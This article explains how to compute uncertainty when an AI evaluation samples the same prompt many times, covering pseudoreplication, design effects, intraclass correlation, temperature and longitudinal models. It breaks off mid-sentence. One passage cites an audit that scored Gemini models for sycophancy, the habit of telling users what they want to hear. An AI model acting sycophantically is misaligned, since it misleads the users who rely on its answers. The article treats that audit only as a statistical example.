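# Repeated samples of the same prompt in AI evaluations: clustered variance and leave-one-cluster-out validation

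## What are the subject and the observation when a model answers one prompt many times?

An AI evaluation measures how a model responds to a set of prompts, such as exam questions, coding problems, or requests that a safe model should refuse. A language model often gives different answers to the same prompt, so many evaluators run each prompt several times and average the results. The data then have the same structure as data from a medical study that measures each patient several times. Statisticians who work with such studies count patients and measurements separately. When they test a predictive model, they often hold out all of one patient's measurements at once, a procedure called leave-one-subject-out cross-validation. Whether these practices also suit AI evaluations depends first on what corresponds to the patient.

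The table below shows two small invented datasets. The left one has systolic blood pressure readings (in mmHg) from three patients, and the right one has a model's answers to three prompts, scored 1 if correct and 0 if wrong.

| Patient | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Mean | | Prompt | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 118 | 121 | 117 | 120 | 119 | | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
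| B | 142 | 139 | 144 | 143 | 142 | | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 130 | 133 | 128 | 129 | 130 | | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |

The twelve numbers in each half are not independent. Patient B's first three readings let you predict the fourth to within a few points, and three correct answers to prompt 1 suggest that the fourth will also be correct.

### Why one prompt gets several answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random. A different draw early on can change the rest of the answer. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, which should make the output repeatable.

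In practice, a model often gives different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to how busy the server is. Computers round their numbers, so (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) can come out slightly different. A server processes requests in batches, and the batch size, which depends on how many other people are using the service, can change the order of the additions. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites the company's test of a large open-weight model, in which 1,000 runs at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. With software that removes the effect of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

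With many recent models, the evaluator cannot set the temperature to zero. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which tested language models on a graduate economics exam, notes that Microsoft's documentation lists temperature as unsupported for reasoning models, while DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts the setting and ignores it. The experimenter sent the DeepSeek model the same prompt twice at a nominal temperature of zero and got the same final answer with differently worded derivations. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists the sampling parameters as removed from Claude Sonnet 5.

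Where the temperature setting has an effect, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering it just to reduce noise, because doing so changes the behaviour being tested. For example, a model that answers a true/false question correctly 60% of the time at its ordinary temperature would answer correctly every time at zero, so the evaluator would no longer be measuring how the model behaves at its ordinary temperature.

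Evaluators sample the same prompt repeatedly for several reasons. Some want a steadier score. *New Report*, from the US standards institute NIST, notes that more trials per question can make an estimate more precise. Others need repeats to calculate the measure they report. One common measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, cites work that drew up to 10,000 samples per problem. Repeats also help distinguish differences in difficulty between problems from variation between runs on the same problem, which a single run per problem cannot do. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, found that two or three runs were enough to estimate both sources of variation on their coding benchmark.

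### Subject, observation and cluster

A subject is a unit that an investigator draws from the population of interest. An observation is one recorded measurement. In the left half of the table, the patients are the subjects and their readings are the observations. In the right half, the prompts are the subjects and the model's responses are the observations. A cluster is a set of observations that share a source of variation, so patient B's four readings form one cluster and the four responses to prompt 2 form another.

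The prompt takes the role of the patient, even though the model is the one answering, because the table contains only one model. The prompt varies across rows, and someone who wants to know how the model would do on other questions of the same kind is generalising over prompts. The roles depend on the research question. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) takes a single response as the unit of observation but names the model, the model under a given condition, or the item as the usual unit for inference. A claim about language models in general would need a sample of models, because collecting more answers from one model doesn't increase the number of models sampled.

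The choice matters when the score is reported with a margin of error. A standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary if the investigator repeated the whole study. A 95% confidence interval is a range from a procedure that captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 such repetitions. In large samples, it extends roughly 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

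The model in the table got six of twelve answers right, a score of 0.5. For n independent right-or-wrong results with average s, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n). With all twelve answers, that is √(0.25/12), or about 0.14. But repeating the study would mean drawing three new prompts, so the natural data points are the three prompt averages (1, 0.5 and 0). Their standard deviation is 0.5, and dividing by √3 gives a standard error of about 0.29, twice as large. Three prompts are far too few for the 1.96 rule, so this example only shows the arithmetic. Likewise, the standard error of the mean blood pressure is 2.9 mmHg if all twelve readings are treated as separate people, and 6.6 mmHg if it is calculated from the three patients' averages.

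More sampling widens the gap between the two calculations. If the model had answered each prompt 400 times in the same proportions, the first calculation would have given 0.014, but the second would still have given 0.29 because there would still have been only three prompts.

### Pseudoreplication

Hurlbert (1984) named this mistake in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*. He defined pseudoreplication as testing for a treatment effect with the wrong error term for the hypothesis, typically because the supposed replicates are repeated samples of one unit or are otherwise dependent. He reviewed 176 ecological field studies and found pseudoreplication in 48 of them, nearly half of those that used statistical tests.

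One of his examples shows why extra samples can make a false finding more likely. An ecologist divides a field in two and sprays one half with a herbicide that, unknown to the ecologist, has no effect on beetles. The halves already had slightly different densities, 52 and 50 beetles per square metre. With three samples from each half, a test at the usual 5% threshold wrongly finds an effect 6% of the time. With 100 samples from each half it does so 42% of the time, and with 300 samples 88%. The test correctly detects a difference between the two halves, but the ecologist mistakes it for an effect of the herbicide. If the ecologist had randomly assigned many small plots to the two treatments, the rate would have stayed at 5% regardless of the number of plots.

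An evaluator would have the same problem if they tested whether a model is worse at chemistry than at physics by collecting 300 answers to one chemistry question and 300 to one physics question. Two questions are rarely equally hard, so the test would probably show a difference even if the model were equally good at both subjects.

The kind of pseudoreplication closest to repeated sampling is the one Hurlbert calls "sacrificial", in which the investigator has several real units per treatment but pools their measurements, which discards the information about how the units differ. In his invented example, foxes can reach two of four plots, and an ecologist compares the sex ratios of the small rodents in them. Males make up 63% and 56% of the catch in one pair of plots, and 60% and 43% in the other. The plot averages, 59.5% and 51.5%, are not far apart, and two plots per group are too few to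 settle much. Pooling the animals changes the comparison to 61% against 44%, which is significant at the 5% level. Nearly all of that result comes from a single plot, which supplied 227 of the 303 animals.

Hurlbert recommends measuring a unit many times where it helps, since repeated measurements give a more precise estimate of each unit. They don't increase the number of units, and he usually advises reducing each unit to its mean and analysing the means.

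The error is easy to make with language models, because generating more responses is easier than writing more good prompts. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, scored 8,830 responses from eight Gemini variants for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, using 350 prompts in seven categories. A finding that demands for praise draw out more sycophancy than unethical requests therefore rests on about 50 prompts per category, not about 1,260 responses. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) avoided the error by computing each statistic first within each prompt's cluster and then across clusters. For one of its measurements, counting every row as independent would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

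Schank argues in *Is Pseudoreplication a Pseudoproblem?* that concern about pseudoreplication rests on misunderstandings of randomization, statistical independence and hypothesis testing. He is right at least that "independent" is an incomplete description, because independence depends on what one already knows. Hurlbert's own example relies on this. He accepts that the 35 animals from one plot are independent observations of that plot, and objects only when someone adds the 16 from a second plot and treats all 51 as one independent sample. Writing down where the numbers come from helps show how both judgments can be true.

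### The two-stage model

Suppose the data arise in two steps.

1. Draw a prompt at random from the population of prompts. Prompt i has a success rate p_i, the probability that the model answers it correctly on a fresh attempt.
2. Draw R responses to that prompt. Each is correct with probability p_i, regardless of how the others turned out.

Repeating both steps for N prompts gives N × R responses. Zhou and colleagues use this model for code, and Miller's framework has the same structure, in which the score on a question is the question's mean plus a random deviation.

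Chance affects both which questions are drawn and how a model answers each one, and two sets of questions can have the same average score with quite different mixtures of the two effects. NIST gives an example from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, where the models in one comparison averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether logical statements are valid. Their results varied less between attempts at the same question on the table problems than on the logic problems, but varied more from one question to another.

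The smallest interesting case is a population of two prompts. The model answers the easy one correctly with probability 0.9 and the hard one with probability 0.1. Someone picks one of them by coin toss and doesn't say which.

Before any answer arrives, the chance of a correct one is (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5. Suppose the first answer is correct. The easy prompt produces correct answers nine times as often as the hard one, so the probability that this is the easy prompt rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The chance that the next answer is correct becomes

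0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

If the first answer had been wrong, the same reasoning would have given 0.18. The first answer provides most of the information about which prompt this is, so a second correct answer raises the forecast only from 0.82 to 0.89. No run of correct answers can raise it above 0.9.

If the person had said at the start that this was the easy prompt, the forecast would have been 0.9 both before and after the first answer, whatever that answer was.

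This is the difference between conditional and marginal independence. Given the prompt, the responses are independent. When the prompt is itself a random draw, they are correlated, because they share whatever p_i the draw produced. The size of the link follows in one line. Two responses to the same prompt are both correct with probability p_i², which averages (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41 across the two prompts. If the responses were unrelated, the figure would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The difference of 0.16 is their covariance, and it equals the variance of p_i across prompts:

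Cov(first, second) = E[p_i²] − (E[p_i])² = σ_b².

If every prompt were equally hard, σ_b² would be zero, and counting every response separately would not distort the uncertainty estimate. The more the prompts differ in difficulty, the less an evaluator learns about the whole population of prompts from a second answer to the same one. If the evaluator cares only about the score on these exact prompts, the pooled calculation can overstate the uncertainty rather than understate it.

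Conditional independence is an assumption. Zhou and colleagues point out that it would fail if a provider stored an answer and served it again, or if the system behind the interface changed during the runs. They had no way to check for either. Repeated tests on people can violate the assumption for a different reason, because a patient can remember the last test.

### Two errors

The first error of treating responses as subjects is overstated precision. The evaluator computes an interval as if N × R responses were N × R prompts, which makes it too narrow for a claim about prompts in general. The average score is the same whether responses or prompts are the subjects, as long as each prompt has the same number of responses.

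The second error, leakage between training and test data, can change the score. It arises when researchers train a classifier on a model's responses, for example a detector that predicts whether an answer is false. They use cross-validation to estimate how well the detector works on new material: they split the data into k parts, train on all but one, test on the part left out, and repeat until every part has been tested on. The result is reliable only if the test part is new to the detector. If the researchers shuffle individual responses into the parts, three answers to a prompt can end up in the training data and the fourth in the test data, so the detector can score well by recognising the prompt.

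Each problem also needs its own remedy, because widening the interval does not correct the score of a detector that trained on the test prompts, and splitting the data by prompt still leaves 350 prompts rather than 8,830. *The Detectability Gap* (2026), which studies hallucination detectors, uses five-fold cross-validation in which no detector scores a prompt that it trained on. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) reports its detectors' results both with whole questions held out and with individual answers held out.

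## How much does each further sample of the same prompt add?

With the two-stage model, we can calculate how much too narrow an interval becomes when we count responses as if they were prompts, and the same calculation gives the value of each further response. Take a benchmark of N = 100 prompts with R = 10 responses to each. Suppose the success rates p_i are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so prompts the model almost never answers correctly are as common as prompts it answers correctly about half the time. The average success rate is then 50%. Few real benchmarks are spread this evenly, but the uniform distribution keeps the arithmetic short, and Miller uses it too.

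### Where the variance comes from

The score is the average of the N prompt averages. Each prompt average varies because both the prompt and its samples are random draws in the two-stage model. By the law of total variance, the variance of a prompt average equals the variance of its expected value across prompts plus the mean of its variance within a prompt.

The expected value for prompt i is p_i, which has variance σ_b² across prompts. A single right-or-wrong response to prompt i has variance p_i(1 − p_i), and the average of R independent responses has variance p_i(1 − p_i)/R. The mean of this over all prompts is μ_w/R, where μ_w is the mean of p_i(1 − p_i). One prompt's average therefore has variance σ_b² + μ_w/R, and averaging over N independently drawn prompts divides that by N:

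Var(score) = (σ_b² + μ_w/R)/N.

More prompts shrink both terms, but more responses per prompt shrink only the term with μ_w.

For the uniform distribution, the mean of p² is 1/3, so σ_b² = 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12 and μ_w = 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. The variance of the score is (1/12 + 1/60)/100 = 0.001, so the standard error is 3.16 percentage points.

The pooled calculation treats the 1,000 responses as independent and gives √(0.5 × 0.5/1,000), or 1.58 points. That is half the correct figure. The reason is that, for right-or-wrong answers, the two components always add up to μ(1 − μ), where μ is the average success rate:

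σ_b² + μ_w = (E[p²] − μ²) + (μ − E[p²]) = μ(1 − μ).

The pooled variance is therefore (σ_b² + μ_w)/(NR), which divides the between-prompt variance by NR as though each response came from a new prompt. The standard error of 1.58 points would be correct if the evaluator had collected one response to each of 1,000 prompts.

### The design effect and the effective sample size

Dividing the correct variance by the pooled one gives

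(Rσ_b² + μ_w)/(σ_b² + μ_w) = 1 + (R − 1)ρ, with ρ = σ_b²/(σ_b² + μ_w).

ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that lies between prompts. It is also the correlation between two responses to the same prompt, because their covariance is σ_b² and each has variance σ_b² + μ_w. It is 0 if all prompts are equally hard and 1 if the model always gives the same result on a given prompt.

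The survey statistician Leslie Kish called the ratio of the two variances the design effect. He introduced it in 1965 for surveys that interview several people from the same neighbourhood, who tend to resemble each other. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to classifiers that label several texts by the same person. Interval widths grow with the square root of the design effect, so a value of 1.5 makes an interval about 22% wider.

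In the example, ρ is (1/12)/(1/4) = 1/3 and the design effect is 1 + 9/3 = 4, so the correct standard error is √4 = 2 times the pooled one. The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would have been equally informative. It equals the number of responses divided by the design effect, which here is 1,000/4 = 250.

The table below shows how the same 100 prompts fare with other numbers of responses. Standard errors are in percentage points.

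| Responses per prompt | Total responses | Pooled standard error | Correct standard error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 3.54 | 4.08 | 150 |
| 4 | 400 | 2.50 | 3.54 | 200 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1.58 | 3.16 | 250 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.50 | 2.92 | 294 |
| no limit | no limit | 0 | 2.89 | 300 |

A second response to every prompt adds 50 to the effective sample size. The next 50 takes two more responses per prompt, and the 50 after that takes six more. Any number of further responses can add at most another 50, even though the pooled standard error keeps falling towards zero as the evaluator collects them.

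The limit has a simple form. With one response per prompt the variance is (σ_b² + μ_w)/N, and with unlimited responses it is σ_b²/N. Repetition can therefore reduce the variance by a factor of at most

(σ_b² + μ_w)/σ_b² = 1 + μ_w/σ_b²,

which is the same as 1/ρ. In the example the factor is 3, so the interval can become at most 1 − 1/√3, or 42%, narrower. Miller works out the first steps towards that limit: two responses per prompt cut the variance by a third, four by a half, and six by five ninths, out of a possible two thirds.

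For a claim about these exact 100 prompts, the σ_b² term drops out, which is why the pooled interval is then too wide.

### What ρ is in practice

Zhou and colleagues measured these quantities for 16 models from five providers in March and April 2026. They used 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. Each model attempted every problem five times with a detailed prompt template and five times with a minimal one, at a temperature of 0.3. They checked the resulting 15,840 programs with LeetCode's own tests. Their summary figures exclude two models whose settings they could not keep consistent with the rest.

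With the detailed template, the median ρ was 0.744, so the formula predicts that pooled intervals are √(1 + 4 × 0.744) = 1.99 times too narrow for a claim about new problems. When the researchers estimated the uncertainty by randomly resampling the problems, the median factor was 2.05. For GPT-4.1, which passed 59.6% of its runs, the pooled 95% interval was 8.6 points wide, compared with 18.2 points for the interval that allowed for the grouping.

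Even an unlimited number of runs per problem would have reduced the variance by a median factor of only 1.34, making the typical model's interval 14% narrower. The factor ranged from 1.05 for Qwen-Turbo to 1.71 for Gemini 3 Flash, which corresponds to intervals 2% and 23% narrower. Repetition helped little because results varied little between runs of the same problem. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems.

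These figures are specific to that setup. Many evaluations that sample repeatedly use temperatures between 0.6 and 1.0, where responses vary more, so further samples would add more. They would also add more on a benchmark with more problems of medium difficulty. The uniform example has many such problems, which is why its limit is 3.

A small ρ can inflate the variance as much as a large one if there are many responses per prompt, because the design effect depends on (R − 1)ρ. Keough's audit of sycophancy in Gemini models has a ρ of only 0.171, but with about 25 responses to each of its 350 prompts, the design effect is 5.15, larger than the value of about 4 for the coding problems. The 8,830 responses give about as much information as 1,716 independent ones, and Keough reports that the published confidence intervals are roughly 2.3 times too narrow. With 100 responses per prompt, a ρ of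 0.03 would give a design effect of about 4.

However, Keough's ρ reflects differences between test conditions as well as sampling noise, because the 25 or so responses to a prompt mostly come from eight model variants under three sets of safety instructions. Repeated answers from one variant under one set of instructions would probably resemble each other more. The finding that sycophancy differed between generations of Gemini held up when Keough retested it prompt by prompt.

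For agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps with tools such as web search, ρ varies widely. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran most of their agents 64 times on each question. ρ ranged from about 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, where an agent must combine facts from several documents, and from 0.304 to 0.774 on GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks. The lowest value came from GPT-4o with search on the hardest GAIA questions, which it answered correctly only 6.6% of the time.

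With 64 runs per question, the design effect is about 20 at the lowest of these values and 50 at the highest, so a pooled standard error would be 4.5 to 7 times too small for a claim about tasks in general. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend the pooled formula for confidence intervals, although later in the same paper they derive the correct split into between-task and within-task variance.

They also propose using ρ to measure an agent's quality, arguing that a higher value means more consistent behaviour. When ρ is high, one run is enough to learn most of what there is to learn about a task. But ρ depends on the tasks as well as the agent. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time on every task has a ρ of 0, because the tasks don't differ in difficulty, even though it rarely fails. The within-task variance μ_w, which the researchers also recommend reporting, measures inconsistency more directly.

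### When the repeated answers are grades

Many evaluations use a language model to grade other models' answers, and some ask it to grade each answer several times. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, collected 52,500 judgments from seven openly available models. Each model judged whether a candidate answer was correct, ten times per item at a temperature of 0.7. On the main set of items, the correlation between repeated judgments ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 across models and prompts, so ten judgments of an item gave as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

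The limit of 1/ρ applies here to each item. For Gemma 3 1B, the smallest judge, ten judgments are worth about 1.12 independent ones, and going to twenty would change only the third decimal place. Zhang and Martinez computed the correlation separately for correct and wrong candidate answers, so it doesn't come from the judges telling the two apart. It arises because a judge repeatedly gets some items wrong. A judge that wrongly accepts an answer once will probably accept it the next nine times, and a majority vote will not correct the mistake.

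Repetition helps more when a judge gives a graded score and the goal is to measure how good one particular answer is. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two OpenAI models scored answers to 29 questions 50 times. Differences between questions accounted for 55.3% of the variance in scores, and the rest came from differences between repeated scores of the same answer. The margin of error on a single score was about 1.2 points, while the average gap between closely matched answers was 0.19 to 0.36 points. Averaging ten independent scores would reduce the margin to about 0.4 points.

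The balance between the two components can also depend on what the evaluator measures in the same responses. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models to think of uses for a plastic bottle. They worded the request in ten ways and collected 100 responses from each model to each wording. The wording explained 36.4% of the variance in how original the ideas were, but only 4.2% of the variance in how many ideas a response contained. Differences between models and in how each model reacted to the wordings made up much of the rest.

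For a single model, the relevant between-prompt variance includes both the general effect of the wording and that model's own reaction to it. This gives a ρ of about 0.82 for originality and 0.31 for the number of ideas. With 100 responses per wording, the design effects are about 82 and 32. These prompts are variations on one request, so the figures are weak evidence of how much separate benchmark questions would differ. But the difference between the two values shows that an evaluator can't estimate ρ for one measure and apply it to another.

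### More prompts or more responses

If new prompts take no effort to obtain, it is best to sample each prompt once. Mustahsan and colleagues show this by fixing the total number of responses at B = NR, where N is the number of prompts and R is the number of responses to each. The variance is then σ_b²/N + μ_w/B, where σ_b² is the between-prompt variance and μ_w is the within-prompt variance. Only the first term depends on how the evaluator divides up the responses, and it shrinks as N grows. In their example, the between-prompt variance is five times the within-prompt variance and there are 400 responses in total. Sampling 100 prompts four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than sampling ten prompts 40 times each. Once the evaluator has used every prompt in the benchmark, only more responses per prompt can improve precision.

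Good prompts are rarely free, however. Someone has to write them, check the answers and make sure that they don't appear in the models' training data. Suppose that a prompt costs c_p to create and a response costs c_g to generate. A budget of B then pays for N = B/(c_p + Rc_g) prompts, and the variance is

(σ_b² + μ_w/R)(c_p + Rc_g)/B.

Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on R: σ_b²c_gR, which grows with R, and μ_wc_p/R, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

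R* = √(μ_w c_p/(σ_b² c_g)).

Zhou and colleagues use this rule to choose the number of runs. Repeating each prompt more times is worthwhile when prompts are expensive compared with responses, or when responses to the same prompt vary a lot relative to the variation between prompts.

In the uniform example μ_w/σ_b² = 2, so ten responses per prompt is best if a prompt costs 50 times as much as a response. If a prompt instead costs $20 and a response $0.10, a ratio of 200, the best number is √(2 × 200) = 20. The original design, with 100 prompts and ten responses each, then costs $2,100 and has a standard error of 3.16 points. For the same money, 20 responses per prompt would allow about 95 prompts and reduce the standard error only to 3.10 points. One response per prompt would raise it to 4.89 points, because the savings would pay for only four more prompts. With 100 responses per prompt, the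 budget would cover 70 prompts and the standard error would be 3.48 points.

Precision therefore changes little over a wide range around the optimum. On their coding benchmark, Zhou and colleagues calculate that repetition is worthwhile when a problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a response, and that their own five runs were optimal if a problem cost about 88 times as much. If problems cost ten times that much, the best number of runs would be about 16, but five runs would give an interval only 1.3% wider than the optimal one. If problems cost a tenth of that, the interval from five runs would be 9% wider than optimal. Their cost model assumes that all problems cost the same and all responses cost the same, and they describe R* as illustrative.

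### Why at least two responses are needed

An evaluator can compute a standard error for prompts in general without knowing σ_b² and μ_w separately, because the spread of the prompt averages reflects both, even with one response per prompt. But calculating ρ, the limit on repetition and R* requires separate estimates of σ_b² and μ_w, which one response per prompt cannot provide.

Suppose one model has a 50% chance of success on every prompt, while another always succeeds on half of the prompts in the population and always fails on the other half. If each answers 100 randomly drawn prompts once, both will get about 50 right, and the results can't show which is which. Yet repetition could remove all of the uncertainty in the first model's score, because σ_b² = 0 and μ_w = 1/4, but none of it in the second's, because σ_b² = 1/4 and μ_w = 0.

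A second response to each prompt shows the difference. The first model's two responses will disagree in correctness on about half of the prompts, and the second model's will never disagree. In general, two responses to prompt i disagree with probability 2p_i(1 − p_i), so half the observed disagreement rate estimates μ_w. In the uniform example, the two responses would disagree on a third of the prompts.

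With R responses per prompt and an observed success rate p̂_i on each, the standard estimates are

- for μ_w, the average of p̂_i(1 − p̂_i) across prompts, multiplied by R/(R − 1);
- for σ_b², the variance of the p̂_i across prompts, minus the estimate of μ_w divided by R.

The subtraction is necessary because sampling noise spreads the observed success rates more widely than the true ones. In the uniform example with two responses per prompt, the observed rates have a variance of 1/6, twice the true σ_b². Adding prompts does not remove this bias. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) tested the correction on a maths benchmark with about 1,000 responses per question, enough to approximate the true values well. The test used only five of those responses per question to estimate how much the difference between two models varied across questions. Without the correction, the typical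 error was 70%, even with a simulated benchmark of 2,000 questions. Mustahsan and colleagues leave out the subtraction, which makes little difference with 64 runs but would noticeably inflate ρ with two or three.

Some evaluators run the whole benchmark several times and report the standard deviation of the total scores. That standard deviation reflects μ_w but not σ_b², because every run uses the same prompts. It also estimates μ_w poorly, because it reduces each run to a single number. In Wang's example of five runs on 100 questions, an estimate of μ_w based on the totals has about 500 times the variance of one based on the individual questions.

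The two or three runs that Zhou and colleagues found sufficient give only a rough estimate of the limit on repetition. Estimates from that many runs on half of their problems differed from the value for the other half by 0.18 to 0.27 on average. Even with all five runs on both halves, the average difference was 0.16, because the halves contained different problems. These errors are large compared with the median limit of 1.34, and with two runs the typical 95% interval was 0.54 wide. An evaluator could still learn from such a pilot that a hundred runs per problem would waste money.

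### Why a lower temperature does not help

Lowering the temperature reduces the variation within a prompt, but it also changes the behaviour being tested and can make the score less precise. Miller shows the loss of precision with the uniform example. Suppose the prompts are true/false questions that the model answers with a single token. At temperature zero, every success rate above 0.5 becomes 1 and every rate below 0.5 becomes 0. This reduces μ_w to zero, but half of the prompts now have a success rate of 1 and half have a rate of 0, so σ_b² rises from 1/12 to 1/4.

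With 100 prompts and one response per prompt, the standard error is 5 points at both temperature zero and the original temperature. At the original temperature, ten responses per prompt would reduce it to 3.16 points and unlimited responses to 2.89. Lowering the temperature to zero turns the variation within prompts into variation between prompts. All responses to the same prompt then have the same result, so adding more leaves the standard error at 5 points.

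The sum σ_b² + μ_w = μ(1 − μ) explains why. For a single right-or-wrong response, the total variance is fixed if the average score stays the same, so when one component falls, the other must rise by the same amount. Wang found this pattern on CRUXEval, a benchmark that tests whether models can work out what short programs do. For differences between pairs of models, the variation from sampling was larger than the variation between questions at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, but the total was similar. Across many benchmarks, sampling tended to be the larger component at temperatures from 0.7 to 1. Wang was comparing models on the same questions, where much of the variation in difficulty cancels out, so this result need not conflict with those of Zhou and colleagues.

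The total variance can change if the average score changes. In Miller's second example, the prompts' success rates are uniformly distributed between 1/3 and 1. At temperature zero, the average score rises from 67% to 75%, because three quarters of the prompts have a success rate above 0.5. The between-prompt variance rises about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16. The total variance for a single response falls slightly, from 0.22 to 0.19, but the score overestimates the model's performance at its ordinary temperature by 8 points.

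A low temperature also makes the pooled calculation more misleading. In the uniform example at temperature zero, ρ is 1 and the design effect equals the number of responses per prompt. Ten identical results for each of 100 prompts provide as much information as 100 observations, but the pooled formula treats them as 1,000 and gives a standard error of 1.58 points instead of 5. An evaluator also can't learn about other temperatures by collecting more responses at one. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, treats temperature as a fixed choice, like the scoring method. The effect of temperature averages out only if the evaluator runs the test at several temperatures.

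Evaluators can remove the sampling noise from some tests without changing the model's behaviour. If the model answers a multiple-choice question with a single token, and the provider discloses the token probabilities, the evaluator can use the probability of the correct answer as the score. Miller recommends this method where possible. It gives p_i directly, so in the uniform example one query per prompt would achieve the 2.89 points that otherwise require unlimited responses. The method does not work when the model reasons in text before it answers, because the probability of the final token then depends on the reasoning the model happened to produce. For those models, Miller recommends sampling each prompt enough times that μ_w/R is small compared with σ_b².

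## How do sampled answers differ from repeated measurements of a person?

The variance formulas for repeated samples assume that, once we know the prompt's success rate, knowing one response doesn't help predict the next. This is seldom true of repeated measurements of a person. A patient whose blood pressure is unusually high in March will probably still have a high reading in April, but may be back to normal by December. Statisticians built longitudinal models to handle such patterns in data on the same people over time. Most of the complexity in those models is unnecessary when an evaluator sends the same prompt to an AI model ten times.

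### What longitudinal models have to handle

Laird and Ware (1982), in *Random-Effects Models for Longitudinal Data*, gave every person their own parameters. In one of their examples, lung volume rises in a straight line with the cube of a child's height, but each child has a different line. The measurements of person i are

y_i = X_iα + Z_ib_i + e_i,

where α contains the effects that everyone shares, b_i contains person i's departures from them, and e_i is the remaining error. X_i and Z_i record the circumstances of each measurement, such as the date or the child's height. The b_i are called random effects because the model treats them as random draws from a population. If D is the covariance matrix of the b_i and S_i is that of the errors, one person's measurements have the covariance matrix Z_iDZ_iᵀ + S_i.

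Liang and Zeger (1986), in *Longitudinal data analysis using generalized linear models*, took another approach, now known as generalized estimating equations. They modelled only the average outcome for people with given characteristics and treated the correlation between one person's measurements as a nuisance. The analyst guesses the form of this correlation, and the guess is called the working correlation. If the model for the average is correct and people are independent of one another, the estimates and their standard errors remain valid in large samples even if the guess is wrong, as Liang and Zeger expected it often would be. A bad guess can still make the estimates less precise. In one of their calculations, each person had ten measurements, and every pair had a correlation of 0.7. An analyst who assumed that only neighbouring measurements were correlated would have needed about four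 times as many people to get the same precision as one who guessed correctly.

The table lists four things that both methods have to allow for in repeated measurements of a person, and what happens to each when a prompt takes the person's place and the model's weights are frozen.

| | Repeated measurements of a person | Separate draws from a frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| Change over time | Children grow, and patients recover or decline | The weights stay the same, and each request starts afresh |
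| Serial correlation | Readings a month apart resemble each other more than readings a year apart | The order of the requests has no effect on the answers |
| Dropout | The sickest patients may stop attending | The evaluator can resend a failed request |
| Uneven visits | People miss appointments or come at different times | The evaluator chooses one number of responses for every prompt |

Dropout is the only complication of repeated measurements of a person that commonly affects sampled answers too, though to a small degree. Liang and Zeger's guarantee requires that the chance of a missing measurement not depend on earlier outcomes. Failed requests can violate a similar condition, because long answers to hard questions are more likely to time out. Suppose a model would answer 60 of 100 requests correctly, but 10 of the 40 wrong answers are lost to timeouts. If the evaluator ignores the missing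 answers, the score rises from 60% to 60/90, or 67%, and a confidence interval computed from the remaining answers does not account for this error.

Zhou and colleagues lost five of 16,000 requests, all from one model on one hard problem. They dropped that problem for every model, which changed no model's pass rate by more than 0.72 points. They counted responses that arrived without usable code as failures, so a model could not raise its score by failing to produce a program.

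### Why any two responses are equally correlated

When a person is measured repeatedly, a common working correlation between measurements k visits apart is α^k. If consecutive monthly readings have a correlation of 0.7, readings nine months apart have a correlation of only 0.7⁹, or about 0.04. Another option, the exchangeable structure, gives every pair the same correlation. For people this is a simplification, and it may not be close enough.

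When responses are drawn separately from a frozen model, any two responses to the same prompt have the same correlation ρ, whether they are the first and second or the first and tenth. This is because every response to prompt i is correct with the same probability p_i and no response affects another, so their order doesn't matter.

In Laird and Ware's notation, each prompt has a single random effect, its own level, and the errors are uncorrelated. They call a model with uncorrelated errors of equal variance the "conditional-independence model". Right-or-wrong answers fit this model except that the error variance, p_i(1 − p_i), differs between prompts and is zero for a prompt that the AI always gets right. The formula for the variance of the score still holds because it depends only on the average error variance, μ_w.

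Repeating a prompt adds limited information because the responses are exchangeable, so every pair has the same correlation. If the correlation between monthly readings of a person k months apart is 0.7^k, ten readings provide about as much information as 2.4 independent ones, and further months keep adding information as earlier fluctuations fade. Ten responses with an equal correlation of 0.7 provide only as much as about 1.4 independent ones, and adding more responses can't raise that above 1/0.7, or about 1.43.

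### When the draws are not separate

Suppose that two responses to a prompt still have a correlation r after we allow for the prompt's success rate. With R responses, the variance of the prompt average around p_i becomes

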